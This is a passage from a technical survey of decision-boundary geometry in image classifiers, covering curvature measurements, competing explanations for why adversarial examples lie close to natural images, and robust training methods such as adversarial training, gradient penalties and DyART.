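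Cauchy's interlacing theorem, a standard result about symmetric matrices, limits the error. With the eigenvalues sorted by size, each true curvature lies between two neighbouring eigenvalues, so including the normal can shift the sorted list by at most one place. The finding that most curvatures are near zero and a few are large would therefore hold even if Fawzi and colleagues had used the formula exactly as printed. An average is less reliable, because one very large value could dominate it. Paiton and colleagues' measurements independently support the negative average near natural images. They also confirm a link between curvature and vulnerability to attack that Moosavi-Dezfooli and others reported in 2018.

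Jetley and colleagues state that they did not restrict the Hessians to directions along the boundary, and they averaged the Hessians before finding eigenvectors. Some of their "curved" directions may therefore reflect how the gradient turns as one moves off the boundary, as in the example F = x1 exp(x2), whose boundary is flat. Their tests of how moving images along those directions affects the classifier's output do not depend on the boundary being curved, so the link between the directions and class identity still holds.

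### Noise and angles along paths between images

In *Persistent Classification*, Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2024) used random noise to study the boundary's shape. They define an image's persistence as the largest noise level σ up to which at least 70% of noisy copies keep its label. If the boundary is flat, an image at distance d from it has a persistence of about 1.9d, whichever side it is on. A difference in persistence between images at equal distances on opposite sides therefore indicates that the boundary bends or that another class is nearby.

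Bell and colleagues followed a straight path from a picture of a goldfinch to an adversarial example that VGG-16 labelled "indigo bunting". Persistence fell sharply around the decision boundary, and they concluded that the boundary curves in favour of the original class. Across many goldfinch pictures, persistence averaged 0.0146 for natural images and 0.0011 for adversarial examples. This difference is weaker evidence of curvature than the drop along the path, because adversarial examples may simply be closer to the boundary.

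Negative mean curvature would produce the drop. To second order, noise changes the margin F_yk on average by

½σ² × (the sum of the second derivatives of F_yk over all pixels)

With negative mean curvature, the second derivatives along the boundary have a positive sum, so noise makes the original class more likely on both sides of the boundary. Even slight curvatures can matter, because the sum has thousands of terms. Results from a one-layer network fit this explanation, since its boundaries consist of flat pieces. On handwritten digits, that network's adversarial examples had an average persistence of 1.68, compared with 0.93 for natural images. In a convolutional network with 64 channels, adversarial examples had a far lower average persistence than natural images, at 0.09 compared with 0.81.

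Bell and colleagues also measured the angles at which straight paths cross the boundary. They located each crossing by bisection and found 5,000 more boundary points very close to it. They used the direction in which these points varied least as an estimate of the boundary's normal. Paths from natural images to adversarial examples tended to cross closer to a right angle than paths between two test images, but both kinds generally crossed at a slant.

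A slanted boundary crossing on the line between two test images is unsurprising. In the 784-dimensional space of handwritten digit images, a line in a random direction typically meets a flat boundary at an angle of only about 2 degrees. Attacks are designed to find a short route to the boundary, and the shortest route meets a smooth boundary at a right angle.

Bell and colleagues found that the loss gradients were not perpendicular to the boundary either, and attributed this to there being more than two classes. When the other classes share a probability of 0.2, the bound given earlier allows an angle of up to 30 degrees. The margin gradient at the crossing would have given the normal directly. It would also have worked for large photographs, where 5,000 points are too few to determine a normal.

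### Two-dimensional slices

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness*, compared slices through the same image. In a slice along random directions, the boundary looked far away. When one axis followed an attack direction, the boundary appeared after a change of at most one brightness level out of 255 in each pixel value.

Dimension alone can create this difference. If the boundary is flat, its distance within a slice is the true distance divided by the length of the projection of the boundary's unit normal onto the slice. For a slice spanned by two random directions in CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, that length is typically about 0.026, so the boundary looks about 39 times as far away as it is.

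Paiton and colleagues draw slices through directions from their search, which keeps distances within each slice accurate. They also include the farthest boundary point they sampled, and some of these slices show the boundary extending well away from the image between two points close to it. But each slice shows only a curve from the full boundary surface. It can't show bends along the thousands of directions outside it, and two regions that look separate in the slice may join elsewhere.

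## Why are decision boundaries so close to natural images?

An l2 perturbation of 0.25 can change a standard network's label for most CIFAR-10 images, though it is far too small to turn a deer into a horse. To first order, a boundary this close means that the margin's gradient is large relative to the margin. Researchers disagree about what makes the gradient so large and which direction the excess points in.

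### Gradients along and off the data manifold

Suppose the natural images near x lie on a smooth surface with k dimensions, inside an image space with n dimensions. The margin gradient g at x is then the sum of a part along this surface, g_on, and a part perpendicular to it, g_off:

‖g‖² = ‖g_on‖² + ‖g_off‖²

The estimated l2 distance to the boundary is F/‖g‖ if we allow any change to the image, and F/‖g_on‖ if the image must stay on the manifold. By this estimate, the boundary is R = ‖g‖/‖g_on‖ times as far away along the manifold.

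A gradient in a random direction has an R of about √(n/k), because it spreads its squared length evenly over all n dimensions. With n = 3,072 and k = 128, R is 4.9 and the gradient makes an angle of 78 degrees with the manifold. A gradient that is nearly perpendicular to the manifold is therefore evidence of a special mechanism only if R is well above √(n/k).

The training labels constrain the classifier only where there are training images. They affect g_on directly, but leave g_off largely free.

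### High dimension

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to the number of pixels. If each pixel value changes by at most ε, a linear score w · x changes by at most ε‖w‖₁, which equals εmn when the n weights have average absolute value m. The maximum change in the score therefore grows with the number of pixel values, while the change to each pixel becomes no more visible. With m = 0.01, for example, altering every value by one brightness level out of 255 can move the score by up to 0.12 for a CIFAR-10 image and 5.9 for a photograph with 150,528 values. They argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, since designers favour nearly linear units such as ReLUs, which are easy to train.

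Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that the average weight size m shrinks as the number of inputs n grows. Training usually starts from random weights whose variance is inversely proportional to n, so m starts out proportional to 1/√n. The effect of the attack then grows as √n. Going from CIFAR-10 to the larger photographs multiplies n by 49 but the effect by only 7.

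They proved that the loss gradient follows this rule in deep ReLU networks, almost regardless of architecture. The proof assumes that the weights have mean zero, are independent between layers and are uncorrelated within each unit. It also assumes that ReLUs switch off half of their inputs independently of the weights. These conditions are realistic only before training, and the theorem does not cover residual networks such as ResNet-50.

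To test whether the rule still holds after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels on a side by copying pixels, then trained similar networks at each size. The l1 norm of the loss gradient still grew as √n, and the networks became easier to attack, but their accuracy did not depend on image size. Adversarial training weakened the effect and eventually removed it, but by then accuracy had begun to fall.

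Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, found that a linear classifier did not become easier to attack when images had more pixels. They argued that as the number of pixels n grows, the score w · x grows along with the change an attack can make to it. When they enlarged handwritten threes and sevens from 28 to 200 pixels on a side, the l2 size of the change needed for the classifier to get 99% of test digits wrong rose from 4.6 to 31. The larger images had 51 times as many pixels, so the typical change per pixel changed little, from 0.164 to 0.155.

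The two results are compatible because the weights have different patterns. Tanay and Griffin's weights resembled the average image of a three minus the average image of a seven. When these weights are multiplied by the pixels of a digit, the products add up, so the score grows as fast as the effect of the attack. With random weights, the products mostly cancel, but an attack that matches the sign of every weight avoids the cancellation.

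Copying pixels also shows where the extra vulnerability lies. The enlarged CIFAR-10 images have identical values within each block of copies, so they all lie in a 3,072-dimensional subspace. Averaging the gradient over each block gives its component along this subspace. If the gradient's entries are independent, averaging over s copies divides their typical size by √s, and the l1 norm of this component stays constant as the image grows. All the growth in the gradient's l1 norm then comes from g_off, which consists of patterns within blocks that no image in the data contains.

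Another line of argument blames the data instead of the network. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, review a theorem by Ali Shafahi and others about classes spread over the whole box of valid images. Suppose that the density of a class never exceeds U and that the classifier assigns less than half of the box to it. A random image of that class is then either misclassified already or within an l2 distance ε of a different label, with probability at least

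1 − U exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

For U = 1 and ε = 1, this is 99.3% for any classifier. For U = 1,000 it is negative, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that the share of the box that natural image classes occupy shrinks exponentially as resolution rises, which makes U enormous. Yet they also found that attacks on the same pictures needed less distortion at higher resolutions. They leave open whether the cause is the data or the networks. Copying pixels adds no information to the images, so the copied pixels show that the networks alone can produce such an effect.

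### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin proposed that the boundary lies at a shallow angle to the data, and worked out the linear case. Consider two classes of two-pixel images with averages of (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The second pixel has a standard deviation of only 0.001. Let the margin function be F = x1 + t x2.

With t = 0, the boundary is the line x1 = 0, at a distance of 1 from the average image (1, 0). With t = 57, the boundary has turned by 89 degrees, but the second pixel typically contributes only 0.057 to the margin, so nearly every image with x1 farther than 0.2 from zero keeps its label. The distance from (1, 0) to the boundary is now 1/√(1 + 57²) = 0.0175, and the shortest step to it is about (−0.0003, −0.0175). This step moves the second pixel by more than 17 standard deviations, to a value that no natural image has.

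If we treat the first pixel as the direction of the manifold, g_on is (1, 0) in both cases. The tilt only adds g_off = (0, 57), which brings the boundary much closer but barely affects accuracy. Tanay and Griffin give a similar example with normally distributed images, whose variance is a million times smaller in one direction than in the other. Turning the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the label of only 0.2% of images, but it reduces the typical image's distance to the boundary by about 84%.

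They attribute strong tilts to overfitting, where a classifier fits accidental details of its training images. In one test, they made images with random noise on the left and solid black or solid white on the right, then replaced 5% of them with pure noise. A regularised linear classifier had a weight vector within 3 degrees of the line between the class averages. Without regularisation, the classifier used faint accidental patterns to fit the corrupted images, and the angle rose to 87 degrees. The adversarial changes then looked like faint noise, as they do for deep networks. For images of threes and sevens, weakening the regularisation increased the angle from 4 to 83 degrees, and the error on new digits was lowest at an intermediate angle.

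Tanay and Griffin only conjectured that a nonlinear version of this process occurs in deep networks. In Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' networks, the test error kept falling throughout training, even after the test loss started to rise and the networks became much easier to attack. At least some of the vulnerability therefore came with better accuracy on new images, which would not happen if overfitting were the whole cause.

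### Dimples around the data

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) argue in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* that training pulls the boundary towards the data manifold. In their account, the boundary first moves close to the manifold, then forms shallow dimples that pass below the training images of one class and above those of the other. When the gradient perpendicular to the manifold is large, shallow dimples are enough to separate the classes.

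They first tested the idea on artificial images with 3,072 values, each generated from 128 hidden numbers, so that they knew the manifold exactly. When the manifold was curved, R averaged 33 for one formula and 18 for another, compared with 4.9 for a random direction. This is good evidence that training can produce a gradient with an unusually large part off the manifold. When the manifold was flat, R was 1.0001, so the gradient lay almost entirely along it.

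For natural images, they approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. They measured R for the changes made by PGD attacks, then repeated the attacks with every step confined to the manifold:

| Images | R for a random direction | Measured R | Distance along the manifold, as a multiple of the unrestricted distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 7 | 3.68 | 3.64 |
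| CIFAR-10 | 4.89 | 5.59 | 6.23 |
| ImageNet | 6.48 | 5.5 | 5.70 |

Attacks confined to directions perpendicular to the manifold had to move images only 1% to 3% farther than unrestricted attacks did. The boundary is therefore much closer off the manifold than along it. The last two columns nearly agree, as the first-order formula predicts if the attacks follow the gradient.

However, a gradient in a random direction would give similar results. The measured R is below the random value for digits and ImageNet, and only slightly above it for CIFAR-10. Shamir and colleagues suggest that the digits behave differently because a linear classifier can separate them, but this does not explain the ImageNet result. They also report that the part of each change along the manifold produced only 8%, 4% and 2% of the change's total effect on the logits. In a linear model attacked along its gradient, this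 share would be 1/R², or about 7%, 3% and 3%, so the measurement adds little information beyond R.

### Weights that training never changes

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove that a long gradient off the manifold can arise without any hammering. Their network has m hidden units and computes

N(x) = Σ_i u_i ReLU(w_i · x)

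Training changes only the first-layer weights w_i, and each step adds multiples of training images to them. If all the training images lie in a linear subspace, these additions do too, and the part of w_i perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random starting value.

These leftovers make up g_off. If the subspace leaves out ℓ of the n dimensions, and a of the m hidden units are active at an image in the subspace, then with high probability

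‖g_off‖ ≥ √(aℓ / (2mn))

For example, 216 dimensions contain 95% of CIFAR-10's variance. If the images lay entirely within those dimensions and half of the units were active, the bound would be 0.48, no matter how long training lasted.

A large gradient does not guarantee a nearby boundary, because the gradient might be different a short distance away. Melamed and colleagues therefore also prove that some change perpendicular to the data flips the label. Its length is at most proportional to N(x)√(n/ℓ) when a fixed share of the relevant hidden units is active. Its direction is the same for every image in a class and opposite for the other class. The proof requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1) log(m²n). With natural logarithms, this limits it to networks with at most eight hidden units for images the size of CIFAR-10's, and about 200 for images with 150,528 values. The bound on the gradient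 does not have this requirement.

Starting from smaller weights shortens the leftover weight components, and l2 regularisation makes them decay during training. Melamed and colleagues show that either change can make the network more robust. Either change, or a difference in architecture, could explain why Shamir and colleagues found almost no gradient off their flat manifold, even though the theorem leads us to expect some.

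### Useful but fragile features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) argued that the gradient follows patterns that really help identify the class but that a small change can reverse. A classifier with two measurements shows how this could happen. The first measurement averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The second averages 0.01 and −0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.002. If the measurements are independent and normally distributed, using the first alone gives an error rate of 2.3%. The best classifier uses both and makes fewer than one error in ten million cases.

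The best classifier weights each measurement in proportion to its average divided by its variance, which gives weights of 4 and 2,500. At the average image (1, 0.01), the margin is 29 and the gradient has length 2,500, so the boundary is only 0.012 away. Ignoring the second measurement would move the boundary to a distance of 1 but make the classifier much less accurate. This boundary is tilted like the one above, but here the tilt improves accuracy on new images.

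The main experiment has three steps:

1. Train a network on CIFAR-10.
2. Change every training image slightly so that the network gives it a particular wrong label, such as "cat" for every bird and "deer" for every cat.
3. Train a new network on the changed images alone, with the wrong labels.

None of the second network's training images looks to a person like a correctly labelled cat, yet the network correctly labels a large share of the original test images, including those of cats. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that the changes to the bird images contain patterns also found in images of real cats.

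Shamir and colleagues interpret the experiment differently. In their model, the first attack moves images of birds to the "cat" side of the manifold and images of cats to the other side. When the second network learns to separate these shifted images by their wrong labels, its boundary ends up close to the original one, so it makes the same decisions as the first network. Both accounts predict that the second network will succeed, so the experiment does not distinguish well between them.

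In a 2019 reply in the journal *Distill*, Eric Wallace trained a new network on unaltered images that an earlier network had mislabelled, using only the wrong labels. The new network also did far better than chance on the true labels. A network can therefore learn from wrong labels without adversarial changes to the images, because the mistakes carry information about what the first network has learned. In another 2019 *Distill* reply, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that did not fool other networks, and a new network trained on them could not learn the true classes. Useful features can therefore explain some adversarial examples but not all.

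### Excess dimension

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) define a class's perceptual manifold as the set of all images, anywhere in image space, to which a network gives that class a probability above 0.9. They argue that this set fills so much of image space that every image is close to every class.

To sample the set, they start from random noise and follow the gradient of the log probability of the class until it passes 0.9. They then estimate the number of dimensions in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ_j of the samples along their principal axes:

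(Σ_j λ_j)² / Σ_j λ_j²

It equals 10 if the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others. The other method compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, and gives only a lower bound when there are few samples.

For a standard WideResNet-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images of a class. For a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it was more than 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20. For CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, it was more than 135,000, whether the caption was "a photo of a bedroom" or a string of random letters.

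Salvatore and colleagues also compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness. The participation ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, reaching about 250 for the most robust networks. In a few classes with especially low ratios, the samples began to look like horses, dogs or deer instead of noise.

The set of images with a probability above 0.9 has the full 3,072 dimensions for every network, robust or not, because any small enough change to such an image leaves its probability above 0.9. The dimension estimates describe how widely the samples spread, which is still informative because a set can be very thin in most directions. But the spread depends on how the samples were made. Random noise already has a participation ratio close to 3,072, and the samples keep nearly all of it if following the gradient from noise reaches a confident label in a short step. The correlation between the estimated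 dimension and the distance from noise is therefore partly built into the method, and a large gradient could cause both a high estimate and a short distance.

The geometrical model also leaves much of the closeness unexplained. It treats the set as an ellipsoid with d dimensions, and the expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 for small d to about 50 when d is 3,072. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, nearly 30 times the 0.25 within which a standard network changes the label of almost every CIFAR-10 image.

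### Telling the explanations apart

Several of the explanations describe different properties of the same gradient. Leftover random weights would produce the √n growth seen with copied pixels and tilt the boundary relative to the data. A network with a large gradient everywhere would also reach a confident label quickly when starting from noise. The network can still have useful features, because one gradient can contain both informative patterns and the effects of leftover random weights.

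If training creates the dimples, g_off should grow during training, whereas if g_off is a leftover from initialization, its length should stay the same. Shamir and colleagues found that the average distance from 100 CIFAR-10 images to the boundary shrank early in training and then levelled off, which favours the dimple explanation. But distance also depends on the margin, so measuring the two parts of the margin gradient during training would be a better test. Loss gradients are less suitable because their length also depends on the network's confidence.

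The leftovers and useful-features explanations make different predictions about whether adversarial examples transfer between networks. Networks that start from different random weights have unrelated leftovers, so a change that exploits one network's leftovers should not fool another. But Goodfellow and colleagues note that the same adversarial example often fools networks with different architectures or training images. Useful features would explain this, because all the networks learn from the same kind of images. Shamir and colleagues list transfer as the main fact their model does not yet explain, and they hope the common shape of the manifold will account for it.

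The most direct test would be to remove g_off. If accuracy on new images then fell, g_off contained useful features; otherwise, it was a leftover or a product of overfitting. Even complete removal would not make a network fully robust. In Shamir and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, attacks confined to the manifold succeeded at an average l2 distance of 1.87, about the same as changing every pixel value by 8/255. Some of these attacks made changes that were meaningful to a person, such as shortening a plane's wings to make it look like a bird.

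## What does robust training do to gradients and boundaries?

Robust training aims to increase the distance between images and the decision boundary. To first order, this distance is the margin function divided by the length of its gradient. A training method can therefore shorten the gradient relative to the margin, stop it from growing between the image and the boundary, or change its direction.

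Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly when an attacker may change them by up to a stated amount. Most of the figures below come from AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. It includes two versions of AutoPGD, one of which aims at chosen wrong labels; an attack that steps to a linear approximation of the decision boundary; and Square, which uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if every attack fails. According to *RobustBench*, the paper behind a public ranking of defences, AutoAttack improved on the original tests of almost all the defences in a large comparison.

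### Adversarial training

Adversarial training chooses the network's weights θ by solving

min_θ Σ_(x,y) max_{‖δ‖_p ≤ ε} L(x + δ, y)

PGD approximately solves the inner problem by taking steps along the loss gradient, or along the signs of its components for the max norm, and moving δ back within the limit after any step that exceeds it.

For small ε, we can replace the loss with its linear approximation. Hölder's inequality gives the largest possible increase:

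max_{‖δ‖_p ≤ ε} L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε‖∇L(x)‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

To first order, adversarial training adds a penalty on the dual norm of the loss gradient. If the attacker's perturbation is bounded in the max norm, the dual norm is the l1 norm.

The first-order approximation can fail badly even for a linear classifier. With two classes, the worst change reduces the margin from F to F − ε‖∇F‖_q. If the margin is 2 and the attack can reduce it by 3, the loss rises from 0.13 to 1.31. The first-order formula gives only 0.48, because the loss gradient grows as the classifier becomes less confident. Multiplying all the logits by 10 doesn't move the boundary and shrinks the gradient penalty to less than 0.0000001, yet the loss under attack rises to 10. A network could therefore keep its gradient penalty small by becoming very confident on its training images, but adversarial training would still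 penalise it heavily.

Training on one-step attacks can also fail because a network can learn to keep its loss low where the single step lands and still have a high loss nearby. Using several steps during training makes this harder. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) trained an ImageNet network on images made with the one-step fast gradient sign method. After 57 passes through the data, its accuracy was 52% against that method but only 9.78% against PGD with 100 steps.

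Successful adversarial training reduces the size of loss gradients. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that the average l1 norm of the loss gradient was 3,892 in a standard Swin-B, a vision transformer that processes an image as a set of patches, and 37 in a robust version. For ResNet-50, the figures were 3,013 and 57. In the robust Swin-B, the norm averaged 11 for images where a PGD attack failed and 76 where it succeeded.

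### Penalising the loss gradient

A cheaper approach is to penalise the gradient directly, without searching for adversarial examples. Andrew Ross and Finale Doshi-Velez trained networks this way in 2017, but later attempts did not match adversarial training on large datasets. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tried again on ImageNet with the objective

0.8 L(x) + 1.2 (ε/σ) ‖∇L(x)‖₁

Here ε is 4/255, and σ = 0.225 accounts for the rescaling of pixel values before they enter the network. They started from a pretrained Swin-B and compared the result with adversarial training that used three PGD steps. The table gives accuracy against AutoAttack in the max norm:

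| Training | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

Against attacks of 4/255, the penalty achieved 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training. Training with the penalty took 1.85 seconds per batch of images, compared with 2.94 for adversarial training and 0.75 for standard training. A heavier penalty raised robust accuracy to 52.48% but lowered ordinary accuracy to about 76%. The small gaps between the two methods at 1/255 and 2/255 may make the penalty look better than it is, since the adversarial training targeted attacks of 4/255.

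The penalty could have made the gradients misleading instead of moving the boundary, so Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran several checks. The network's accuracy was 54% against PGD with 100 steps and 63.59% against adversarial examples made for the adversarially trained network. If the penalty had only hidden useful gradients, the examples made for the other network would probably have lowered accuracy more than the direct attack did. Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks lowered accuracy by only 0.02 percentage points. Together with the gradient-free attack, these checks are good evidence that the robustness is real.

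The activation function strongly affected how well the gradient penalty worked. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with ReLU and with GeLU, a smooth alternative, and tested the networks with AutoAttack at 4/255. With the gradient penalty, robust accuracy was 6.82% for ReLU and 30.00% for GeLU. With adversarial training, it was 31.60% for ReLU and 32.64% for GeLU. The ReLU network also lost most of its ordinary accuracy under the penalty, falling to 16.94%.

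Lowering the penalty during training requires calculating how each weight affects the loss gradient. A ReLU unit contributes a fixed amount to the logit gradients when it is on and nothing when it is off. Slightly shifting the point where it switches usually has no effect on that contribution, so the derivative does not reflect the jump that a larger shift would cause. A GeLU unit's slope changes gradually, which provides a usable signal for training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that this explains why earlier gradient penalties did poorly. Their own method was also sensitive to the training algorithm and needed an adaptive optimiser and a low initial learning rate.

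On CIFAR-10, at a max-norm limit of 8/255, the gradient penalty reached 39.60% and adversarial training 42.05%. This comparison is less impressive because adversarial training can do much better. RobustBench's public ranking includes networks of similar size that exceed 51% without extra training images.

### Penalising changes in the gradient

A short gradient at the image does not prevent the loss from rising faster farther away. For a step of length r in a given direction,

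L(x + ru) ≈ L(x) + gr + ½cr²

where u is a unit vector, g is the slope of the loss in that direction and c is its second derivative. Suppose the label changes once the loss has risen by 1, and the slope is 1. The label changes at a distance of 1 if c is 0, at 0.5 if c is 4 and at 0.33 if c is 12.

Curvature regularisation, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and others proposed in 2018, acts on this second-order term. It adds a penalty proportional to

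‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖²

where h is a small distance and z is a unit vector along the signs of the loss gradient. The penalty is zero if the gradient stays the same over this step. RobustBench gives the resulting ResNet-18 a robust accuracy of 38.50% on CIFAR-10, in the max norm at 8/255, and an ordinary accuracy of 83.11%.

This method penalises the curvature of the loss, which differs from boundary curvature. For two classes, the second derivatives of the loss are

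∇²L = p_y(1 − p_y) ∇F∇Fᵀ − (1 − p_y) ∇²F

The first term comes from softmax and is present even when the boundary is flat. A network can therefore reduce the curvature of its loss by shortening its margin gradient or becoming more confident, without changing the shape of the boundary. Paiton and colleagues measured the boundary itself, so their results are better evidence that adversarial training flattens it.

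Loss curvature still helps explain the remaining gap between the gradient penalty and adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the largest second derivative of the loss in any direction, ignoring its sign. At the original images, it averaged about a million for the standard Swin-B, 0.79 with the gradient penalty and 0.75 with adversarial training. The average l2 norm of the loss gradient there was 0.31 for both robust networks. On the way to an adversarial example, however, both the gradient and the curvature grew faster in the network trained with the penalty. This fits the accuracy figures, which are close for very small attacks and diverge for larger ones.

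### Moving the boundary away from vulnerable images

Xu and colleagues asked how each training step changes the distance from an image to the boundary. Let x̂ be the nearest boundary point, F the margin function against the strongest rival, and θ′ the rate at which the weights change. As the boundary moves, x̂ moves with it, and the margin there stays at zero:

∇_x F(x̂) · x̂′ + ∇_θ F(x̂) · θ′ = 0

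In the l2 norm, the shortest step to the boundary runs opposite to ∇_x F(x̂). The boundary distance d therefore changes at the rate −∇_x F(x̂) · x̂′ / ‖∇_x F(x̂)‖. Substituting from the first equation gives the speed of the boundary:

d′ = ∇_θ F(x̂) · θ′ / ‖∇_x F(x̂)‖_q

Xu and colleagues prove that this formula also holds for other norms, where q is the index of the dual norm. A positive speed means the boundary is moving away from the image.

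In the two-pixel linear model with w = (3, 4), raising the constant b by 0.1 moves the boundary 0.02 away from every image in the positive class and 0.02 closer to every image in the negative class. One change to shared weights can thus protect some images while making others more vulnerable.

Xu and colleagues measured how often one step of adversarial training moves the decision boundary closer to the images used in that step. They ran the step on a batch of CIFAR-10 images with two partly trained ResNet-18 networks. The first had so far had only standard training, and the second had a robust accuracy of 42%. Among correctly classified images within 8/255 of the boundary in the max norm, the boundary moved closer to 28.8% in the first network and 29.4% in the second.

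This result applies to individual training steps. The boundary may approach an image in one step and retreat in the next, so the result does not show that adversarial training leaves 29% of vulnerable images worse off in the end. Xu and colleagues also used a search that finds locally nearest boundary points, which may not be the nearest overall, so their speeds may be for the wrong part of the boundary for some images.

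Their own method, Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART), adds a cost for each correctly labelled image that depends on its distance d from the boundary:

h(d) = exp(−αd)/α if d < r₀, and 0 otherwise

The penalty falls more steeply when the boundary is close to the image, so training gives priority to the most vulnerable images. To save computation, DyART replaces the highest rival logit with a smooth function of all the rival logits. This approximate boundary is always at least as close to the image as the real one, so pushing it back to a given distance ensures that the real boundary is at least that far away. In the experiment on the first network, among images within 4/255 of a boundary, DyART reduced the share whose boundary was approaching from 29.2% to 15.3%.

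With the CIFAR-10 settings, α = 3 and r₀ = 16/255, an image at the boundary gets only 1.21 times the weight of one just inside r₀. Most of the prioritising comes from ignoring images beyond r₀.

Xu and colleagues tested DyART on WideResNet-28-10 with AutoAttack in the max norm. At 8/255, robust accuracy was 54.69% for DyART, 53.20% for ordinary adversarial training and 54.28% for TRADES, a variant that balances accuracy on clean images against stability under attack. At 16/255, TRADES was slightly more robust than DyART but 2.6 points less accurate on clean images. Training DyART with 10 million additional synthetic images raised its robust accuracy to 63.89%, a much larger gain than the 1.5 points from replacing ordinary adversarial training with DyART.

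### Do gradients point at the nearest image of another class?

The gradient's direction has to be measured separately from its length. In *Quantifying the Preferential Direction of the Model Gradient in Adversarial Training*, Bigolin Lanfredi, Schroeder and Tasdizen (2020) measured whether the gradient points towards the nearest possible image of another class. They used the linear estimate of distance to choose the rival class c with the nearest boundary, then computed the cosine of the angle between −∇F_yc and the step from x to the nearest image of class c. That image is a plausible example of class c and usually lies well beyond the boundary.

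The measure has a simple link to robustness when the boundary is flat. Take two images of different classes on opposite sides of it, both correctly labelled. Their distances to the boundary add up to

‖x₂ − x₁‖ cos φ

where φ is the angle between the boundary normal and the line joining the images. If the images are 10 apart and the cosine is 0.1, the two distances add up to only 1. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues prove this for classifiers that are linear around both images, provided that each image's class is the other's nearest rival.

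Nobody knows the nearest possible image of another class for a photograph. They therefore used a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones, and searched for its closest output in the rival class. They measured robustness as the size of a max-norm PGD attack that makes half the labels wrong, shown here for pixel values between 0 and 1:

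| Images | Training | Average cosine | Attack size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Standard | 0.075 | 0.086 |
| Handwritten digits | Alignment penalty | 0.592 | 0.163 |
| Handwritten digits | Adversarial | 0.181 | 0.277 |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| CIFAR-10 | Alignment penalty | 0.025 | 0.006 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 0.041 | 0.012 |

The alignment penalty favors a larger cosine during training. It made the networks more robust, which suggests that gradient direction itself affects robustness. But on the digits, networks trained with the penalty were much better aligned and much less robust than adversarially trained ones, so alignment cannot fully explain robustness.

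The cosine for CIFAR-10 is also very small, at 0.041, which corresponds to an angle of almost 88 degrees. A random direction in 3,072 dimensions typically has a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.018. Errors in the generated images lower the measured value. In a test on simple artificial images, the estimated step had a cosine of 0.66 with the correct one. If the estimates for CIFAR-10 were about as good, the true average would still be only about 0.06. Adversarial training makes gradients lean slightly towards the nearest image of another class, but they remain almost perpendicular to that direction.

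Across CIFAR-10 networks adversarially trained at various strengths, the correlation between robustness and the gradient's alignment with the direction to the nearest image of another class was 0.996. The correlation was nearly as high, at 0.994, for an older measure that compares the logit gradient with the image itself. A high correlation therefore does not show that the direction to the nearest image of another class is the one that matters.

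### Do recognisable gradients make a classifier robust?

Following the gradient of a robust model often adds features that people associate with the target class. Researchers call such gradients perceptually aligned. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the converse by training for these gradients and then measuring robustness. Their objective is

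L(x) + λ Σ_k [1 − cos(∇z_k(x), g_k(x))]

where g_k is a chosen target direction for class k. One simple choice is the step from x to the average image of class k. If every logit gradient equals the same multiple of this step, x cancels in the margin gradient, which then runs along the line between the two class averages.

The cosine does not depend on gradient length, but a change in the gradient's direction alone can still change the boundary distance. If the logit gradients point along differences between natural images, the part of the margin gradient perpendicular to the data manifold shrinks. Removing that part entirely would multiply the boundary distance by R, according to the estimate in the previous section.

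Ganz and colleagues also took target directions from a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to remove noise from images. Such a model estimates the gradient of the log probability density of noisy images, with or without a given class. Subtracting one from the other gives

∇ log p(y | x_t) = ∇ log p(x_t | y) − ∇ log p(x_t)

where x_t is a noisy version of the image. They then tested the classifiers on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack:

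| Network and training | No attack | l2, 0.5 | Max norm, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 93.61% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-18, class averages | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| ResNet-18, diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial in l2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
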